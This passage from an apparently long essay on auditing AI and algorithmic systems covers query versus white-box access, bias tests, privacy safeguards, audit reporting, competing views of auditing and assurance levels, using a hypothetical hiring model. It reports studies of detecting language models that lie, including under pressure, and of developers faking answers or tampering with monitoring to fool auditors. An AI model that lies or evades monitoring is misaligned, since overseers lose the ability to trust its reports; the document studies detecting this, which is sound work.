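Queries worked much better on medical prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. One kind of flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a particular group of patients, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 27%. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could submit made-up patients and see the predictions but could not see the weights. It audited each model three times.

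GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A program that the researchers wrote, knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24 planted flaws. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all. A hospital that received such an audit would need someone to check each finding before acting on it.

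Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks and asked it to describe what the networks computed. On a scale where 1 means a perfect description, the auditor scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Liu and Yang made this comparison only on networks without planted flaws, so the result does not show whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

The task was also well suited to testing with queries. Each model took only 25 inputs, mostly simple facts such as age and blood pressure, and the groups with underestimated risk made up 6% to 13% of patients. An auditor who queried the model with invented patients could easily include some from a group that large. A flaw triggered by one unusual sentence among billions of possible ones would be much harder to find.

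### Bias that ordinary queries missed

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found a case where white-box tests revealed more than black-box tests. They had language models make simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. The usual black-box test for bias swaps words that identify a person's group, such as "he" for "she", and checks whether the decision changes. A model could pass that test and still respond to less obvious signs of gender, such as occupation.

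Their own method finds a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to gender. The auditor then removes explicit mentions of gender from a loan application, for example, shifts the signals along that direction, and checks whether the model's credit rating changes. The tests consistently indicated that decisions depended substantially on characteristics such as gender, even where word swaps suggested little or no bias.

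Shifting a model's internal signals might put it in a state that no real application would produce. Cyberey and colleagues addressed this concern by checking their results with a different way of changing the text, which confirmed risks that the standard word swaps had missed. This supports their method. White-box access helped the researchers discover the bias, but an auditor could have found it from outside with a better set of queries.

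### Audits without the company's help

Many auditors of online platforms work without the platform's cooperation. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, a working paper from the German research institute WIK, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) reviewed published audits of whether platforms remove illegal and harmful posts and whether online shops favour their own products. They concluded that auditors can sometimes do meaningful work with very restricted access, but that a platform's help can make the results considerably more precise and easier to generalise, and makes it easier to establish causes.

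Outsiders can collect a platform's public posts and count how many illegal ones are still online. This suggests how much the platform's filter misses, but not why. To find the cause, a researcher would want to submit posts that differ in only one respect and see which ones the filter removes. Few researchers can responsibly upload harmful material to a live platform, so they usually need the company to run the test. Advertising is easier to study from outside because researchers can buy harmless adverts and see who receives them, although that can be expensive.

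Outside methods have other drawbacks. Platforms may forbid automated data collection in their terms of service and block accounts that attempt it. Researchers sometimes create fake accounts to imitate particular kinds of user, but the imitation is imperfect and becomes less convincing over time. In one study, researchers surveyed users about content moderation because they could not get the platform's records of what it had removed.

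Harpenau and colleagues are also cautious about the deepest form of access, reading an algorithm's code. It should in principle be the most informative method, but real code is long and complicated, and companies are unlikely to write misconduct into it explicitly. Harmful behaviour more often emerges when the system runs, so Harpenau and colleagues recommend combining methods. Their review may make outside audits look more productive than they are, because researchers who are refused access and learn nothing have little to publish.

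### The risk of leaks

Developers object that deep access could leak trade secrets, weights or personal data. Stolen weights would also put the public at risk if they let someone misuse a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues think that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level companies already accept. They support this with proposals and with practices from other industries, not with trials on closed AI models.

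An auditor can test a model's weights through a restricted interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers already offer customers similar access. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't fully protect them, because someone could reconstruct them from some test results. Still, a ban on sharing any weights would be stricter than necessary, since a small subset probably reveals little.

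Secure rooms are technically simpler and allow more flexible tests, but auditors have to travel and the company controls the building. Casper and colleagues compare them to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In the METR investigation at OpenAI's offices, investigators had access to confidential AI records but could not run the main model, so their visit did not test whether a secure room protects weights.

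Legal duties can cover what auditors remember as well as what they copy. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, follow common professional standards and face penalties if they use a client's information for personal gain. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to rivals, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. But they are unsure whether a company could give visiting auditors equally strong reasons to keep its secrets without new laws. Penalties also can't retrieve weights that someone has already published.

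### Protecting personal data during an audit

For personal data, the auditor may be able to work with statistics instead of individual records. Harpenau and colleagues describe a design for checking whether an algorithm shows content fairly to different groups:

1. The auditor supplies some trial content and lists of people whose group is known.
2. The platform runs its algorithm separately for each group and calculates how relevant it considers the content for each person.
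3. It adds random noise to the results, using differential privacy, so that nobody can learn much about any individual.
4. It returns only the distribution of scores for each group, which the auditor compares.

With typical settings, the noise means the auditor needs about four times as many people to get an equally accurate result. If the same factor applied to the applicant-ranking model, showing that it breaks the four-fifths rule could take about 14,000 people per group instead of 3,500. Small employers would rarely have that many applicants. The auditor also has to trust the platform to run the right algorithm.

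Other privacy measures can damage an audit more. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated fairness audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the simulated auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. They found that removing or anonymising parts of individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors, even in simple comparisons between groups.

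Harpenau and colleagues report that summary statistics with added noise were reliable unless the noise was very heavy or the sample small. Synthetic records, which imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, were unreliable in at least some cases. Leaving out some columns did no harm as long as the important ones remained, but it was not always clear in advance which those were. An auditor may therefore get a more accurate answer from good summary statistics than from thousands of altered records, but can use them to answer only the questions someone thought to ask beforehand.

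Zaccour and colleagues also warn that an organisation could hand over poor data, claim credit for transparency, and leave the auditor unable to detect a disparity. The DUO audit in the Netherlands shows that a better arrangement is possible. Its rounded counts from Statistics Netherlands were detailed enough to reveal the bias, but this worked because Statistics Netherlands, a trusted public body, already held the missing data. A private employer checking for disability bias might have no such partner.

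### Stating the access in the audit report

Readers of an audit need to know what access the auditors had. A finding of "no bias" means much less if the auditor saw 200 invented applications than if they saw a year of real ones. Both sides of the argument over defaults could accept this, and Casper and colleagues make it one of their two main conclusions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for audit reports. A report would identify the auditors and describe what they evaluated and how. It would also disclose their access and resources, possible conflicts of interest, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Auditors would have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

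Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on evaluations of advanced AI models, measuring how much each report disclosed. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access, computing power or time, and none gave enough for full marks. Just three reported on matters such as how the company had chosen the evaluators or who had paid them. None explained what change to the model would make the results out of date. A low score does not mean that the evaluation itself was poor.

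Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two required or recommended that reports disclose the evaluators' access and resources. These were the EU's AI Act, together with a draft of its code of practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety.

For the applicant-ranking model, a useful statement could be short. The auditor might report having ten working days, unlimited queries to the version in use at the time, and 2,000 real applications with applicants' sex recorded, but no hiring outcomes, weights or training data. Readers could then see that the audit can support conclusions about selection rates, but not about whether the model overlooks good female candidates.

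Writing such a statement takes little time, but completing the whole checklist could be a burden for small audit organisations. Some details may also be confidential, and Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting these. They do not fully solve the problem of auditors who misdescribe their access. Other fields deal with false reporting through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits, which are easier to bring once an auditor has made a specific claim in writing.

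## Five views of what makes an audit meaningful

Readers who know exactly what access an auditor had can still disagree about whether the audit was worth doing. Much of that disagreement comes from five views of what an audit is for, and most people hold more than one of them.

| View | What its holders want to know | Themes they favour | Access they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the organisation manage its system properly? | Governance, documentation, security, quality | Records and interviews, sometimes the model |
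| Outcomes | What does the system do to people? | Fairness, quality | Queries or logs, plus data on real people |
| Inspection | How does the system work, and how did the developer build it? | Robustness, hidden behaviour | The model's internals, code and training records |
| People affected | Whose interests does the system threaten? | Fairness, privacy, transparency | Contact with those people, and details of how the system is used |
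| Graded assurance | How confident does anyone need to be? | Whichever risks are most serious | More as the stakes rise |

### Checking that the organisation is in control

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) advises internal auditors to approach AI as they approach everything else, by evaluating and improving risk management, governance and controls (the checks that prevent or catch mistakes). Internal auditors already know the company's objectives and processes, and in the IIA's view they don't have to be data scientists to understand what AI can do. They should advise on AI projects from the start but not run them, because running them could compromise their independence.

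A good argument for this view is that AI systems keep changing. A fairness test of the applicant-ranking model covers one version on one date, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If the developer updates the model every month, the retail chain depends on the developer's routine for testing updates, so an auditor has to examine that routine.

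IT auditors also want to know whether management is in control, but they pay more attention to the technology. ISACA's framework, which Clark (2018) set out in *The Machine Learning Audit*, follows the stages of a standard data-mining project. In *Machine Learning Audits in the 'Big Data Age'*, Clark also recommends examining a model's weights when they are available, so not everyone who holds this view relies on paperwork alone. According to Sewandono, NOREA's framework emphasises quality because IT auditors expect better systems to have fewer and less severe technical risks.

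The main objection is that a company can fully control a system that treats people badly. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company may just get better at producing the records auditors like to see, which can lead to the audit-washing that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes. Internal auditors may also share the blind spots of the teams they review, which is why *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by US government agencies, calls internal audit "necessary but not sufficient".

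Defenders of auditing controls can reply that they never promised proof. The IIA's 2024 framework, for example, aims for "reasonable assurance". They can add that a company without controls might not notice when a good system turned bad. These points strongly support checking controls but do little to justify checking only controls.

### Measuring what the system does

People who want audits to measure outcomes care more about what happens to the people an AI system ranks, scores or diagnoses than about how a company runs the system. *AI auditing* says that one of the most concrete steps towards accountability is to assess and report a system's performance and impact in a way that has consequences.

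Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed published audits and identified four ingredients of a successful one: a system that the public encounters, a suspected problem, a baseline for comparison, and a metric. The baseline matters because an auditor can almost always find some metric that suggests unfairness. Suppose women make up 40% of applicants to the retail chain but 30% of the top 200. Measured against the applicant pool, the model appears to disadvantage women. But if women made up only 25% of recruiters' shortlists before the software was introduced, the model looks like an improvement. Both comparisons are accurate, so the auditor has to justify the choice of baseline.

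Measuring outcomes may require little access to the model. In an experiment for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models that treated two groups differently to varying degrees. They then trained a second neural network to act as the auditor and estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for the two groups. They varied the size of the auditor network, how many queries it received, and how much of the model's internals it could see.

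| What the simulated auditor got more of | Reduction in average error, for a gap measured from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Queries (from 4 up to 100), with a network of at least moderate size | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing capacity | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the model's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The likely reason is that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. This supports Cen and Alur's case for starting with queries, at least for simple fairness measures. But the models had only five inputs, and the simulated auditor always knew each invented person's group, which auditors of real hiring software often don't know.

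Critics object that auditors may come to treat the metric as the goal. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's SMACTR procedure, warns against this and advises auditors to record what their measurements leave out. For example, an auditor who measured only women's selection rate would miss a penalty for disabled applicants. Bandy responds that auditors should make metrics transparent and compare them with a convincing baseline. Outsiders can then dispute the choice of metric more easily than they could dispute an auditor's opinion of a company's governance.

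### Inspecting how the system works

Other auditors want to know why a system produces its results. Casper and colleagues argue for examining the model's internals. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* focuses on the engineering process and recommends fieldwork inspired by ethnography, in which auditors interview the people who built the system and find out who was involved in each decision.

Inspection can also help an auditor who doubts the company's honesty. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with a plausible-looking response the model had given to a different input. They used the AUC, as in the sepsis studies, to measure how well a simulated auditor separated false answers from honest ones. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.5), however many queries it made.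 Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Access to two of the model's three internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with full access, the auditor was far from reliable on average. Goyal and colleagues also note that a developer could fake the internal signals, though faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

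The results were better when they tried to detect lies by four large language models.

| What the simulated auditor had | AUC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. A company could therefore give auditors most of what they needed for this task without opening the whole model.

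The same experiment supports the main objection, that auditors can misread what they find inside a model. The simulated auditor was trained on models told to lie. With full access and the most data, it scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but an average of 0.67 on kinds it had not seen. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, more access lowered its scores, to near chance on two of the models. Goyal and colleagues suspect that it had learned signals specific to its training examples.

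The best reply is that this is a reason to validate methods on several kinds of lies before relying on them. These figures are also a lower limit, since a better-designed method might do more with the same access. But a lie detector's failure to find lies doesn't show that a model is honest.

### Starting from the people affected

The European expert group that wrote ALTAI started from fundamental human rights, and more than a third of its questions concern stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, turn this concern into a procedure:

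1. Describe the system's purpose and setting, including how people use its output.
2. List everyone it could affect and the interests it could threaten.
3. Score the system on 13 metrics, including societal bias, accuracy, transparency and potential for abuse.
4. Judge how relevant each metric is to each interest.

The auditor then looks for metrics on which the system does badly and which are highly relevant to someone's interests. For applicants to the retail chain, part of the result might look like this:

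| Metric | Model's performance | Relevance to a fair chance of the job | Relevance to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal bias | Poor | High | Low |
| Transparency about how the developer uses applications | Poor | Medium | High |
| Stability of scores | Good | High | Low |

The auditor would flag bias as a threat to applicants' chances and secrecy about data use as a threat to their privacy. The procedure also requires the auditor to look beyond the model. Brown and colleagues point out that a loan officer's use of a risk score may do more harm than any statistical bias in the score. In the retail chain's case, the auditor would ask why recruiters stop reading after 200 applications and who would benefit if they read 300.

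To do this, auditors need to talk to people as well as test the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, lists surveys and interviews with users among its audit methods, but says they give a rough picture of problems that auditors could then investigate further.

Some critics go further and argue that audits should not be the main remedy. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that audits regulate procedure when the law should set firm limits on what companies may do. Companies can treat required documentation and testing as a routine business expense. In its view, audits also make those with the fewest resources mainly responsible for holding companies to account, and draw attention away from whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. It is more favourable to narrow inspections by regulators, such as an Australian investigation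 of the travel website Trivago's algorithms, because the inspectors had a clear definition of the harm they were looking for.

This criticism still has supporters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than they protect people. It also says that New York City's hiring law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

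Critics often object that audits that start from people's interests are vague. The AI Now Institute itself says that attempts to assess systems in their social context tend to have poorly specified benchmarks. Brown and colleagues reply that an audit can take context seriously and still be consistent and repeatable. But they call their framework a sketch and say that auditors still need standard scoring rules, so they haven't yet shown this. Without those rules, two auditors could easily disagree about whether a metric's relevance is "medium" or "high".

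### Matching the audit to the confidence required

Supporters of graded assurance want audit reports to show how thorough the search was, since an auditor who finds no problem may have looked for three weeks or three years. They also want deeper audits where a mistake would do more harm. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* contrasts a chatbot that answers common questions on an agency's website with a system that decides whether to deny someone welfare benefits. Akula and Garibay's rule for matching access to risk is an early version of the same idea.

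*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the most detailed version, with four AI Assurance Levels. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Each higher level requires more access, time and auditor independence, and lets auditors rule out more.

| Level | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Who does the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team |
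| AAL-2, moderate | Careless safety practices, and test results selected to look good | Problems in anything they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations with stricter independence rules |
| AAL-3, high | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
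| AAL-4, very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several auditors, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they could say they repeated the company's safety tests and confirmed that it followed its own rules before release.

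At AAL-3, everything the company does is within scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. The auditors could say that no secret training run had exceeded an agreed size. Someone who believed that the company would exploit every chance to cheat would need AAL-4 instead when the stakes were very high. Its auditors could confirm that a company had obeyed restrictions even if it had tried hard to evade them. The proposal suggests that governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

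*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and says the most advanced ones should reach AAL-2 soon. It projected that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of 2026. The outside investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents that summer was much more limited than an AAL-2 audit. It lasted six days, whereas AAL-2 takes months. According to Goyal and colleagues, it covered seven questions agreed in advance and was the only external investigation of the incident.

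The main difficulty with graded assurance is that someone has to judge the risk before the audit has measured it. A company that looks safe may get a shallow audit that finds no reason for a deeper one. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly addresses this by letting auditors change the scope as problems emerge and telling them to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason. It also suggests higher assurance levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, since outsiders can often judge those incentives without an audit.

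Another problem, based on Goyal and colleagues' results, is that how much access helps depends on the audit's question as well as the risk. Hiring is a high-risk use, but an auditor who wants to compare selection rates may gain more from another thousand applications than from the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues propose that rules specify a combination of access, data and computing power for each type of audit.

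### Whether a framework's coverage follows from its authors

If these views shape audits, people with different views should write different frameworks. Sewandono argues that they do, and attributes what the fourteen frameworks cover mostly to their authors' professions and purposes.

The IIA's original framework fits this explanation well. Internal auditors specialise in how businesses control their processes, and Sewandono labelled 46% of the framework's questions "management of system" and 29% "control". But an emphasis on control is not unique to internal auditors. A ten-question framework about machine learning from the German Informatics Society has the highest share of control questions, at 50%.

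NIST's framework is hard to explain by its purpose. Sewandono records its motive as protecting individuals and communities from "inequitable or undesirable AI outcomes", yet only 1% of its items concern fairness, while 47% concern documentation. Sewandono attributes the documentation to NIST's perspective as a regulator. That may be right, but it uses profession to explain a result that purpose does not. If either can be chosen after the results are known, almost any framework can be explained this way.

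A framework's length explains its breadth better than its writers' backgrounds do. ALTAI, written by a multidisciplinary expert group, has 135 questions, and NOREA's framework, written by IT auditors, has 124. They are the only two that cover all 23 of Sewandono's subjects. NIST's 72 items cover 20 subjects, and ISACA's 14 questions cover 12.

Publication date may also matter. ISACA and NOREA both represent IT auditors, but management accounts for 7% of the questions in ISACA's 2018 framework and 28% in NOREA's 2021 framework. Sewandono already gives date some role in the thesis, describing the ISACA and IIA frameworks as early attempts.

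Frameworks are also written for particular readers. The NBA, the Dutch accountants' professional body, wrote its own guide to AI, *Leidraad AI in control*, and refers readers who want a more technical framework to NOREA's. NIST wrote for organisations that design and use AI, which may be why so many of its items call for documentation.

Finally, authors copy from earlier frameworks. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), takes its questions from two of them, so its coverage partly reflects other people's priorities.

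Fourteen frameworks are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since the two from 2018 are also short and introductory. Authorship plausibly affects what a framework emphasises, and length mostly determines how much it leaves out. A fairer test would be to predict a new framework's coverage from who wrote it, before anyone labels the questions.

### One decision about the ranking model

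Suppose the retail chain has to decide whether to use the applicant-ranking model for another year. Auditors have established the following:

- The developer tests every release and records the results.
- Women reach the top 200 at 0.86 times the rate of men.
- The model marks people down for career breaks. A manager at the developer knew this and approved it in writing, because it made the model better at predicting whom the chain had hired in the past.
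- The chain does not tell rejected applicants that software ranked them.

An auditor concerned with control would probably recommend renewal, because the developer found an issue and dealt with it under its own procedure. An auditor who measures outcomes would note that the model passes the four-fifths rule for women, but might also want selection rates for people with career breaks. An inspector could retrain the model without information about career breaks and see which candidates rank higher. The inspector might also suspect that the improved accuracy only reflects recruiters' old prejudices.

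Someone who starts from the people affected would talk to applicants who had taken time off for illness or to care for a relative, and might oppose renewal until the chain tells applicants about the software and lets them ask for a human review. A supporter of graded assurance would first want to know how much of the evidence depends on the developer's unverified claims, and whether that is good enough when people's jobs are at stake.

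Most of these auditors are answering different questions, and a single report could include all their findings. But an auditor's time is limited, and a month of interviewing applicants leaves a month less for retraining the model.

The views can also lead to different verdicts. The control auditor sees the manager's written approval as evidence of good management, while an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent sees it as evidence that the developer knew about the harm and accepted it. Deeper access would not settle this disagreement, because both know the same facts. The retail chain or lawmakers have to decide whether employers may penalise career breaks at all.
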